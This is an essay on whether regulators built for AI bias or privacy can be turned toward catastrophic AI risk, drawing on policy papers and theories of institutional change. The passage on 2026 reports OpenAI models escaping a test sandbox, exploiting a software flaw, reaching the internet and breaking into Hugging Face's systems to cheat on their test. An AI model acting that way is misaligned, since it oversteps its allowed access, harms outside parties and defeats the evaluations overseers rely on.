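# Whether AI regulation aimed at other problems can be redirected toward catastrophic risks

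## What redirecting AI regulation means, and the case on each side

Governments regulate AI to prevent discrimination by employers and lenders, keep products safe, protect personal data and control what appears online, among other reasons. Many of the first AI laws and offices were created for purposes like these. Newer rules address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether because people misuse AI systems or because the systems act on their own. Redirecting AI regulation means using the powers, staff and knowledge that a government built up for one of the older purposes to reduce catastrophic risk. This might save years of building new institutions, but it might also fail because an existing body's legal duties, employees and supporters all tie it to its present work.

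New York City law requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The duty falls on the employer even if another company developed the tool, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Bias is measured with a federal rule of thumb called the eighty per cent rule. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. That is below 80 per cent, so it counts as a sign of discrimination.

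An office that has spent five years checking audits like these would have employment lawyers, a few statisticians, a form that employers submit every year and a line in the budget. If the legislature then asked it to oversee a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its day, the office would have to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive the people who test it. The eighty per cent rule has no bearing on either question, and the company that trained the model is not one of the employers who submit the form. Still, the office would know how to read technical documents that a company would rather keep to itself, and it would have some practice in telling a real audit from one done for show. How much would that experience help it oversee a frontier model?

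### The parts of regulatory capacity

A regulator's capacity consists of its legal powers, staff, channels of information, money and public standing, and some of these are easier to redirect toward catastrophic risks than others.

A power to demand documents, order an audit or impose a fine has much the same form whatever the harm. Guha and colleagues show how easily an agency can turn one legal tool into another. A duty to register a model becomes a duty of disclosure once the agency publishes what companies file. A duty to disclose scores on set tests works much like an audit, and if officials must review the audit before release, the company in effect needs a licence. It is much harder to extend a power to situations the law doesn't cover. Hiring law applies when an employer uses the software, but the dangers of a frontier model may arise well before that. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025),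 in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive would form while the developer trains the model, and that users could do little to detect it. Some dangers don't involve use at all, such as a foreign government stealing an algorithm or an unvetted employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. To cover these dangers, lawmakers would have to amend the statute, which would take up much of the time that redirecting it was meant to save.

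Existing staff would be less useful for work on catastrophic risks than one might hope. Guha and colleagues cite figures showing that the US Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time posts, 15 of them for attorneys. Those posts suit a civil rights programme but do not supply people who know biology, computer intrusion or the training of large models. Such people are scarce, and Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for far more powerful AI, that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. A redirected office would have to compete for them just as a new office would, though it would keep its lawyers, its statisticians and its experience with companies that claim trade secrets.

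Information channels are probably the easiest part of AI regulation to redirect. Several American regulators, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, already run systems for reporting accidents and near misses. Guha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, partly because it takes little technical or institutional capacity to set up. A legal duty to report, a secure place to send the report and officials who can keep it confidential are useful for any subject. The questions would have to change, since regulators can't detect sabotage from yearly selection rates for job applicants. But reusing these channels may save less effort than reusing other parts of regulation, because there are so few frontier developers that new channels to them are easy to build. Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration that would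 have required roughly five companies to each send one email every few months to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department.

A legislature can move funding whenever it chooses. But every analyst reassigned to frontier models leaves many hiring cases behind, so people will underestimate the downside of redirecting regulation unless they count the work that stops.

Public standing may be the hardest thing to transfer. Job applicants, civil rights organisations and employment lawyers benefit from the imagined office's present work and have fought for its budget. They have no particular reason to fight for a team that studies pandemics, and may resent it. Developers and intelligence services may hesitate to share secrets with officials they know only from hiring audits. Still, a reputation for fairness would help with both groups, and a new body would need years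 to earn one.

### Misaimed at what, and how to tell success

A hiring law that reduces bias does what lawmakers intended. Calling it misaimed assumes a different goal, and people who study AI policy disagree about which goal AI regulation should serve.

Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), wants regulators to pay more attention to extreme events. He takes the term "black swan" from the study of financial crises, where it means a hugely consequential event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. He found that the American and European proposals of the time did too little about general-purpose systems on which many other products depend, the spread of AI tools to people who would misuse them, and damage to social and political institutions.

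Guha and colleagues, by contrast, call the destruction of humanity a speculative risk and bias a concrete one. They examined a widely reported 2023 exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and were given four possible pandemic pathogens and advice on how to obtain them. They found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers. If they are right, an office that stopped auditing AI hiring tools in order to study bioweapons would be switching to a worse target.

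The Wikipedia comparison concerned chatbots of mid-2023 and is now dated. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock could cite reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had done what no encyclopedia can and found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. These reports have little bearing on pathogen risks, and none on how much a fair chance at a job matters. Better evidence on catastrophic risk can change how urgent the new task is, but the old one still matters.

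For people who want oversight of catastrophic risk, redirecting existing regulation succeeds if it provides adequate oversight sooner or at lower cost than a new body would. Oversight is adequate when officials can find out what a developer is doing, judge whether it is dangerous, and make the developer change course if it is. An office that takes on its new duty within months still doesn't provide adequate oversight if it can't make sense of what developers send it.

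A redirected office can fall short of an ideal agency and still be a better choice than a new one, which would face its own delays. Winter and Bullock expect that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal authority will take years. Guha and colleagues count at least eight US agencies with some authority over AI. They warn that Congress or the president would have to divide those powers between the existing agencies and any new "superregulator", which might then draw away the few technical staff those agencies have.

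### The argument for reuse

The clearest statement in favour of redirection comes from Stix and Maas (2021) in *Bridging the Gap*. They write that existing regulatory initiatives do not always transfer directly to new AI problems, but can often serve as "second-best tools" for a fast response. They acknowledge that this has pitfalls but think it is often better than waiting for new policy, which tends to be slow and reactive. They make the point only in passing, in a paper about something else, and give no example of an agency that redirected existing regulation in this way.

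Stix and Maas write mainly about cooperation between people who worry about different harms, which is relevant to redirecting because of the constituency problem. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support a practical measure without having to agree on why. They think it suits cases where the practical need is urgent and the underlying dispute will not end soon. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They suggest four areas of AI policy where such an agreement could work: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities shape what people perceive and want. For example, a campaigner against surveillance and a philosopher who fears that one generation will fix its values on all later ones can support the same limits on manipulation.

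For the hiring office, the hope is that redirection would not have to hurt its old supporters. A duty on developers to test their models before release and publish the results would help a civil rights group and a biosecurity researcher alike. There is historical evidence for this hope, though it concerns scientists more than officials. Stix and Maas credit a united community of experts with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, and they describe how biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. They cite nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel in 2003 left the field caricatured. None of these cases involved an agency with a legal mandate and staff changing its job. They show that coalitions can form across disagreements, which is necessary for redirecting regulation but far from sufficient.

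Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also wanted to join the two camps in an earlier comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They call it a mistake to treat near-term issues such as privacy and algorithmic bias as disconnected from long-term ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Their argument is about research and debate, and they don't extend it to public agencies.

Kolt gives a reason to think the connection is technical as well as political. He treats racially biased predictions of reoffending and medical chatbots that promoted self-harm as early cases of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what people want rather than a crude proxy for it. If he is right, an auditor who finds that a hiring tool scores well on its target measure but still chooses badly has seen a small version of the larger danger. Stix and Maas list this among the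 points on which the camps divide, with some researchers seeing today's failures as small-scale previews and others thinking the inference unwarranted.

Kolt also recommends that governments hold a portfolio of regulatory strategies, diverse enough that they will not all fail for the same reason. This gives some support to keeping an existing office involved, but not to giving it the whole task. He also recommends that the strategies be highly scalable, which audits of one employer at a time hardly are.

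Existing legal powers are also useful because new laws are hard to pass. Only 27 bills became law in the US Congress in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock. California's whistleblower law, for example, protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law. It covers most people at frontier AI companies, although it wasn't written with AI in mind. But a model may be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law, and the protection doesn't extend to warnings about such a model. California's newer frontier AI statute, known as SB 53, covers warnings about catastrophic risk, but only from employees whose job is to assess or manage that risk.

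The Biden administration also relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, for its reporting rule for frontier developers. None of the companies concerned objected to the basic idea during the public comment period, but some conservatives objected to the use of that statute. Relying on an existing law let the administration start quickly, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

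Finally, agencies that start early gain experience. *Radical Optionality* makes the most developed case for building capacity before anyone knows exactly what it will be for. Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that AI as momentous as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and from deep uncertainty about what form it would take. They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on information, expert staff and the ability to test models, but should avoid heavy rules for now. They argue that agencies that begin collecting sensitive information today will have learned how to protect and interpret it by the time it matters, while those that begin in an emergency will make worse decisions and be careless with companies' secrets.

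This is only partly an argument for reuse. Winter and Bullock want more money for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, for its European counterpart and for sector regulators. They do not propose turning an office that handles AI bias into a regulator of frontier models. Their reasoning supports building capacity that is general from the start. It does not settle whether capacity built around a narrow rule would work as well, and they are wary of early rules.

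### The argument that early rules lock in mistakes

Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. This is known as path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later changes harder. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress passed it to get ahead of home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The figure of 27 bills also supports their warning, because if new statutes are hard to pass, so are repairs to bad ones.

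Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives the most detailed account of how a technical assumption gets into law and then fails. For several years developers made models more capable mainly by using more data and computing power in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Regulators therefore used the amount of computation as a sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Companies then found other ways to improve models. "Reasoning" models give better answers by using more computation when responding to a question, which a training threshold does not count. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when reports suggested that the returns to pretraining were shrinking, and he acknowledged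 that others disputed this. His argument holds even if pretraining keeps working, as long as other methods also improve models.

A California bill, SB 1047, shows how fast this can happen. The final version, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

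The rules in Caputo's essay are frontier rules, which were written with catastrophic risk in mind from the start and still became outdated. The essay is therefore good evidence that a new body writing new rules for the right purpose can lock in a mistake, but poor evidence that laws about bias or privacy make an especially bad foundation. Caputo approves of placing frontier rules on top of older rules for areas such as housing and consumer protection, because the older regulators can then stick to what they do best. That is an argument against redirecting the older regulators. But he also suggests that China may be the best prepared for a more crowded field of developers, and one reason he gives is that its government created a registry for algorithms in 2021 and later widened it to include frontier AI. Here he counts conversion, the turning of an existing arrangement to a new purpose, as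 a strength.

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize laws that regulate how AI is used. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, which would have applied a form of civil rights law to AI. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect a person's access to work, insurance, banking and similar goods. Bills like it appeared in at least a dozen states. The problem was that the bill's definition of a decision included the small choices that lead up to a large one. An employer advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the ad, might therefore have needed an impact assessment. Such rules would not have affected a model that had learned in training to deceive its users.

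The objection to regulating uses of AI has two parts. First, such a law fixes today's assumptions about how people ought to use a technology whose uses are still changing. Second, few officials understand frontier AI, and a rule that covers millions of harmless acts uses up their attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the law apply to companies instead, for example to any that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI, which in the United States would mean five to ten firms. They do not directly discuss redirecting agencies, and they leave room for some rules about use, so long as frontier policy does not depend on them.

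Guha and colleagues raise the most awkward objection for the hiring office, which is that regulatory goals can conflict. People who study bias want open models, which outsiders can download and inspect, but people who fear catastrophic misuse may want to restrict those same models because nobody can recall a dangerous one after release. An official who has spent five years pressing companies to open their models would now have to press some of them to close theirs. More training does not remove that difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which goal takes priority.

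Guha and his co-authors do not oppose reuse, however. They advise against a single new AI agency and want incident reporting modelled on systems that other regulators already run. For bioweapons, they suggest inspecting laboratories and auditing companies that synthesise DNA instead of relying on AI law. Some of these companies do not belong to the industry group that screens orders. Biosafety officials might have the capacity most worth redirecting toward this danger.

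Some internet forum posts are more bluntly pessimistic. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* claims that regulations will almost certainly be misdirected and that misdirected regulations reduce effective safety work. The post supports this with invented stories, meant more as illustrations of a pattern than as predictions. The stories are useful as a list of things to look for, but they cannot show how often those things happen.

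### How each side answers the other

Defenders of reuse can reply that lock-in is mostly a fault of wording, since people can learn from administering a bad threshold even when the statute keeps it in place. Winter and Bullock would have legislators leave the definition of a frontier model to an agency, which could revise it without losing its staff. Defenders can also reply that waiting does not preserve the chance to choose a framing later. Stix and Maas expect the framing of AI policy to become harder to change whatever anyone does, and they note that other groups may set it first by talking of an arms race between nations. The critics also reuse existing regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan take from banking and insurance both the idea of supervising whole companies and the legal tests that stop a firm from splitting itself up to stay under a threshold.

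Critics have answers to most of these arguments. Staff and rules are hard to separate because an office hires the people its rule requires, and a discrimination mandate produces an office with 15 attorneys among its 24 posts. The coalition behind the office may also break up. Stix and Maas concede that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because the parties never discussed their reasons and so don't know in advance which new question will break it. Open models look like such a question. A badly drafted agreement may also settle on a vague principle, such as responsible development, that commits nobody to anything.

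Another objection to building government capacity of any kind is that governments may misuse it. Caputo thinks capacity is essential, but says that officials with detailed control over a technology people depend on could abuse those people's rights. Winter and Bullock point to the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which, as they see it, the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against an American company over a contract negotiation. If so, this was also a case of redirecting existing powers. Neither essay concludes that governments should stay weak, but Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list of proposals because of this risk, and prefer capacity that is hard to turn against citizens, such as skill in testing models.

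On the narrow question, the positions in these papers are closer than their titles suggest. None supports putting the hiring office, as it stands, in charge of a frontier model, and several favor using its reporting system. The disagreement rests partly on a guess about how much time regulators have. If a regulator must act within a year, there is a good case for using a second-best tool. Over ten years, a purpose-built body will probably catch up, and the old office's habits would then be a drawback with no offsetting benefit. The other unknown is how strongly an agency's first task shapes the way it handles a second. Measuring that would require the records of agencies that have tried to take on a second task, which the coalition histories in Stix and Maas and the outdated thresholds in Caputo don't provide.

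### Why priorities moved in 2026

This debate was long mostly about the future, but it became less so in 2026. In April, Winter and Bullock pointed to Claude Mythos Preview and argued that a company that released a model with similar skill at finding software flaws, without warning anyone, would probably have broken no law but might still have caused serious harm.

OpenAI confirmed that in July two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking. According to Stan, this was the first documented case of an AI agent escaping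 a test on its own and attacking a different company.

A law about uses would have given the hiring office no authority over this incident. The models were still being tested, so there was no customer, employer or decision about anyone's job to regulate. The incident happened inside a developer's own operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan had said a year earlier such laws would not reach. A duty to report incidents would have applied if the office had one that covered developers, but judging the report would have taken people who understand both computer intrusion and model training.

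On 2 August, days after the news, the European Commission gained powers under the AI Act to demand documents from frontier developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. According to Stan, the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff.

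## Theories of how institutions change purpose or resist it

The hiring office is a hypothetical example, but political scientists have studied real institutions under pressure to do something new for decades, mostly in fields such as pensions, labour law and pollution control. Some explain why an institution becomes harder to change the longer it operates. Others observe that old institutions often do things their founders never planned, sometimes without any change to the rules.

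### Why early choices become hard to reverse

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, calls a process path dependent if each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns. People often use "path dependence" more broadly, to mean only that the past matters.

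Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. After three reds in a row, it is four fifths. But if the urn already holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, adding one more red ball raises the share of red only from 50 per cent to about 50.05 per cent. The mix therefore settles at a ratio nobody can predict at the start, and early draws affect it much more than later ones. In real cases, an inferior option can win because it got ahead early.

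The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology, and the economist Douglass North argued that all four also apply to institutions. These conditions are easy to find in the hiring office.

- Set-up costs: an organisation that has paid heavily to get started can do more of the same cheaply. The office has already paid for its filing system and its legal guidance.
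- Learning: people get better at running a complicated system by running it. After five years the staff can spot a sham audit quickly, but they would be beginners at most other work.
- Coordination: some practices are worth more to each user when others adopt them too. Employers, software companies and private auditors all keep their records to suit the same comparison of selection rates, so a new measure would disrupt all of them at once.
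- Adaptive expectations: people back the option they expect others to back, which helps make the expectation come true. An auditing firm that expects the law to last will train staff for it, and then has a reason to want it to last.

Some of these conditions favor redirecting the office. Set-up costs, and learning that carries over to new subjects, are reasons to keep an existing office instead of founding another, which is much of the argument for reuse. Coordination and expectations, however, tie people to the current rule. Path dependence is therefore a strong reason to expect difficulty in abolishing the office, but a weaker one to expect difficulty in giving it more work.

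The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that increasing returns often trap people in bad choices. They argue that if a better technology exists, investors can profit by backing it, so markets rarely stay with an option that people could have known was worse. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build one. Politicians also have short time horizons, competition between political institutions is weak, and it is often hard to tell whether a policy has failed. He concludes that increasing returns are probably at least as common in politics as in markets, and harder to reverse.

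### How programmes create their own defenders

A programme also changes what people own, know and want, and those people then influence later policy. Political scientists call this policy feedback. It can turn even opponents into defenders. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, give the example of German trade unions, which opposed a system of training within firms when it began in the late nineteenth century. As more of their members earned its certificates, the unions gained an interest in keeping and controlling the system.

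The defenders of an institution need not share a purpose. A chapter by Alan Jacobs in the same book describes how President Franklin Roosevelt chose to finance American pensions from workers' contributions, partly to stop populists from expanding them recklessly. In the 1950s progressives supported this arrangement because it gave workers a moral claim to their pensions, and fiscal conservatives supported it because it limited the growth of pensions. It later protected pensions from conservatives who wanted to cut them.

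For the hiring office, feedback would produce private auditors who earn their income from the audits and advocacy groups that use the results in court. Both would defend the office's present work. But feedback would also protect a new task once it had its own users, such as insurers and researchers who relied on the office's reports about dangerous models. The new task would be vulnerable until then, and for catastrophic risk that could take a long time, because people can't know that the office saved them from a disaster that never happened.

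### Resistance that legislators build in

Legislators often deliberately make an agency hard to redirect, because they know they may be unable to correct it later. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explain why with a two-dimensional model of bargaining between lawmakers, though one dimension is enough to show the main result.

Suppose a rule can have any strictness from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants 3, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 8. There is currently no rule, which counts as 0, so all three gain by agreeing on 5. The agency then enforces the rule as if they had agreed on 7. The House and Senate want to return to 5, but the president prefers 7 and vetoes the change (in the model, Congress cannot override a veto). If the agency instead enforces the rule at 9, all three want something lower, but the president will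 accept nothing below 7, which is as close to 8 as 9 is. In both cases, the three cannot restore their original agreement, even though their preferences have not changed.

McCubbins and his co-authors think something like this happened to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Courts read them as requiring the government to prevent clean air from deteriorating significantly, which the lawmakers had not expected. Congress could not restore its original bargain, but in 1977 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency more elaborate rulemaking procedures, which made further surprises less likely.

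Such procedures include a duty to announce a proposal, hear objections and publish the evidence, which gives the law's supporters time to act before the policy changes. The burden of proof also matters. American drug makers had to show a drug was safe before selling it, whereas chemicals stayed on the market unless someone showed they were dangerous. An agency with little money for its own research depends on information from well-organised groups. McCubbins and colleagues expect legislators to use such tools to give the groups that fought over the law a continuing role, and to favour the groups the winning coalition wanted to help. If those groups come to want something different, the agency's policy should change with them without a new statute, which McCubbins and colleagues call "autopilot".

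Autopilot suggests one way of redirecting the hiring office. Procedures that gave civil rights organisations influence over the office would help push it toward the new task if those organisations came to see deceptive AI models as a threat to the people they represent. Otherwise, the same procedures would keep the office on its current task.

However, agencies do not always favour the groups that a law was meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines how the US agency that runs Medicare handled public comments on a reform of doctors' fees. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means, but the comment procedure did not give the intended beneficiaries the advantage that the theory predicts.

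Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) argues that a law's opponents help shape the agency that carries it out. In Moe's account, the groups that win a new agency fear that their enemies will one day control it, so they protect it with detailed rules and independence from politicians, even if that makes it somewhat less effective. The opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for features that will weaken the agency. The American workplace safety law of 1970, one of Moe's cases, split the work among three bodies. The Labor Department would set and enforce standards, an institute in another department would do the research, and an independent commission would hear appeals.

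Anyone who wants to redirect an AI office should therefore find out who wanted its awkward features. Companies that bargained for a slow appeals process, for example, will defend it even if it looks like a drafting mistake, and it will delay the new work as much as the old. Such delays could seriously weaken oversight of frontier models, which developers replace within months.

### Gradual change

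Institutions can still change. In the early nineteenth century the British House of Lords was a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, and the Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it. Instead, successive governments reduced its powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. Mahoney and Thelen point out that it has since become a significant defender of civil liberties.

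Some theories trace changes in an institution's purpose to the gap between a rule as written and how people apply it. Nobody can write a rule that covers every future case, and the people who apply a rule seldom wrote it. Changes that start in this gap or work around it take four forms.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones, sometimes slowly, as when market institutions spread in China at the expense of state control. In layering, lawmakers keep the old rules and add new ones beside them. Conservatives in several European countries could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones and hoped the balance would shift toward private pensions.

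Institutional drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Opponents can therefore weaken it just by blocking increases. Conversion occurs when people actively put a rule to a new purpose without changing its wording. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", but corporations later persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade too.

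According to Mahoney and Thelen, which of these forms a change takes depends on whether defenders of the present arrangement have strong means, formal or informal, of blocking change, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rule. They also expect a different kind of person to lead each form of change.

| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Wide discretion in applying the rule |
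|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering, led by "subversives", who obey the rules while working to replace them | Institutional drift, led by "parasitic symbionts", who exploit a rule they depend on |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement, led by "insurrectionaries", who attack the rules openly | Conversion, led by "opportunists", who use whatever the rules allow |

Defenders of a rule who hold strong vetoes can stop its repeal, which rules out displacement. Mahoney and Thelen think strong vetoes also make conversion difficult, since defenders can often block a new way of applying the rule. But a veto doesn't prevent neglect, and it may not prevent additions. Discretion matters because conversion and drift depend on a gap between the text and what officials do with it. If the text leaves no such gap, reformers have to write new rules.

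### The hiring law in the table

New York's hiring law contains almost nothing that an official could reinterpret to use against a model that might help make a biological weapon. Because the law leaves officials little discretion, it will probably change through layering or displacement.

Whether the table predicts displacement or layering depends on how strong the vetoes are. A city council can amend its own laws by an ordinary vote, which suggests that vetoes are weak. If so, the table predicts displacement, and a council alarmed about frontier models could repeal the audit requirement and write a different law. But civil rights organisations could make repeal very damaging politically for council members. If their resistance amounts to a strong veto, the table predicts layering. The council would keep the audits and add a section requiring developers of the models used in hiring software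 to report dangerous behaviour.

Now suppose the law had required the office to prevent "serious harm from automated systems" and left it to define the harm. Weak vetoes would allow conversion: the head of the office could announce that serious harm included a model deceiving its testers, and start asking developers for test results. Strong vetoes, according to the table, would lead to drift. The office would keep auditing the hiring tools it knew while employers moved to general AI agents that its forms did not cover, and nobody would have the votes or the courage to change the forms.

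The exercise exposes a problem with the table, which is that Mahoney and Thelen treat discretion in interpreting a rule and discretion in enforcing it as one condition. The actual hiring law may give officials little of the first and plenty of the second. They can't decide that it covers bioweapons, but they can decide how many employers to inspect. Lax inspection would let the law drift without making conversion any easier. Only discretion over what a rule covers helps much in redirecting it.

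### When the original purpose disappears

Organisations sometimes look for a new purpose because they have achieved the old one. The sociologist David Sills studied the best-known case in *The Volunteers* (1957). The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, founded in 1938 with President Roosevelt's backing, ran March of Dimes campaigns to raise money for polio research and patient care. In April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the foundation had helped fund, worked. The foundation had a national staff, local chapters across the country and many experienced volunteers, but the disease it had been set up to fight was about to become rare.

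Sills called adopting new aims in such a situation the succession of goals. He thought the foundation was well placed to do this, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against one disease. In 1958 it took up birth defects, arthritis, and viral diseases other than polio. It later concentrated on the health of mothers and babies and took the name March of Dimes.

This is an encouraging case for reuse, but the foundation had three advantages that an AI office would probably lack. Its old task was nearly finished, so moving staff did not leave many polio patients without help, whereas a bias office's work is not expected to end. It was also a private charity, so its leaders could choose a new cause without asking a legislature. And the new cause was close to the old one. Volunteers could raise money for children with birth defects in much the same way as they had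 for children with polio, but testing a model for deception requires different methods from checking selection rates.

The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA), which Mahoney and Thelen mention, changed more gradually. As society became more secular, new leaders moved it from a mainly religious mission to general community work. It did not have to complete its original task first, but the change took a long time, and people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI may not think they have that long.

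### Delay, entrenched categories and the problem of evidence

Capoccia (2016), in *When do institutions "bite"?*, argues that theories of gradual change make institutions look easier to reshape than they are. He says an institution can give its defenders the means to resist pressure from below.

One way to resist reform is to control its timing. People who decide when a reform comes up for a decision can wait until the public loses interest and the coalition for reform falls apart. This is a danger for AI policy because attention tends to follow incidents. For example, an agency head who did not want responsibility for frontier models could have responded to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by commissioning a study. By the time the study appeared, there might have been little pressure to act on it.

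The other is the repeated use of the same categories across connected laws. West Germany's laws on parties, associations, public employment and free expression all distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatened the democratic order. Courts and officials kept to that distinction for decades, despite heated public disputes. Capoccia thinks judges and officials avoid readings that clash with well-established categories because they have a reputation to protect. He cites earlier work by Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh that measured such consistency by counting in how many of nine policy areas a state used ethnic categories.

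Discrimination law would probably score high on a similar scale, since American rules on employment, housing and lending all use categories such as race and sex. That makes a bias law dependable but hard to convert to another purpose. A term like "serious incident" has fewer settled associations, so it might be easier to extend to sabotage by an AI system, although its meaning would also start to settle over the first few years of cases.

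Capoccia also disagrees with the table about vetoes, the point that matters most here. He suggests that conversion may be especially attractive where strong vetoes make the formal rules hard to change, because reformers then turn to courts and officials. Mahoney and Thelen's own examples seem to support him. The US Constitution is extremely hard to amend, yet people have used its short clause on interstate commerce to justify labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights laws in the 1960s. The law that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 nearly failed in Congress, and the compromise that passed was deliberately weak. Commission staff and civil rights groups then brought cases to the courts, which turned the law into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

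The bargaining model explains how this can happen. Once an agency or court has moved a policy to a point that a veto holder prefers, that veto holder can block attempts to reverse the change. A veto over changes to the statute can therefore help conversion, while a veto over how officials apply the statute hinders it. The table does not distinguish between these two kinds of veto. Separating them would remove most of the disagreement, but counting the chambers of a legislature would no longer be enough to place an agency in the table.

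The four forms are also hard to tell apart in practice. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complain that scholars had named drift, conversion and layering without giving clear signs to distinguish them. They propose observable indicators for several of these processes and check them against existing studies of political economy.

For an AI rule, a researcher could begin by comparing the legal text at two dates, and then the cases that officials handled. New text added beside the old would indicate layering. If the text had not changed, a new kind of case would indicate conversion, while the same kind of case in a changed market would suggest drift. But if an agency kept its statute and published guidance saying that an "audit" now included a test for deception, one researcher might count this as layering and another as conversion.

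### Which AI rules could change purpose

Together, these theories suggest that the best candidates for conversion are broadly worded duties and powers that do not depend on a particular harm, such as a duty to report serious incidents or a power to demand documents. Conversion is more likely to succeed if officials can extend the rule without taking anything from its current beneficiaries, and if they act before auditors, companies and courts have settled on a narrow reading. It also helps if the legislature is too divided to reverse them.

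Rules that depend on a number are hard to reinterpret. Nobody can read a ratio of selection rates as a measure of deception, and the computing thresholds that Caputo criticised are just as fixed. Such rules are likely to drift until someone adds to them or replaces them. Winter and Bullock's proposal to let an agency define frontier models would make adaptation easier by giving officials more discretion. But McCubbins and Moe would expect legislators to constrain that discretion with hearings, deadlines and appeals, so an agency might have much less freedom than its statute suggests.

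These predictions are only partly testable. When a rule is broadly worded and the legislature is divided, as is true of a good deal of American federal law, Mahoney and Thelen predict drift while Capoccia sees an opening for conversion, so either outcome will seem to confirm one of the theories. Researchers also tend to discover how flexible a rule was after someone has stretched it. Few readers in 1890 would have expected the Sherman Act to be used against unions. Capoccia notes that discretion is difficult to measure unless a rule sets a precise number. A fair test would require people to score AI rules for discretion and vetoes now, then compare those scores with what officials had done several years later.

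Pierson's account implies that redirecting an office should be easier after two years than after twenty, but it doesn't establish whether five years is already too late. It also implies that the outcome is hard to predict at the start. The theories of gradual change also barely address whether an institution does its new job well. Judges turned the Sherman Act against unions just by reading a phrase differently, but an office that reinterpreted its statute would still need people who could tell whether a model was deceiving them.

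## Models of agencies with several tasks, and a worked comparison with starting afresh

Even if lawmakers gave the hiring office clear legal authority over frontier models, its staff would still have to divide their time between the old work and the new. Finished audits are easy to count, but a year in which the staff prevented a disaster looks the same as a year in which none was coming. Economists have studied jobs like this for decades, and their models give reasons to expect staff to neglect work that can't be counted.

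### Rewarding only the work that officials can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also shifts their effort toward the tasks that earn it.

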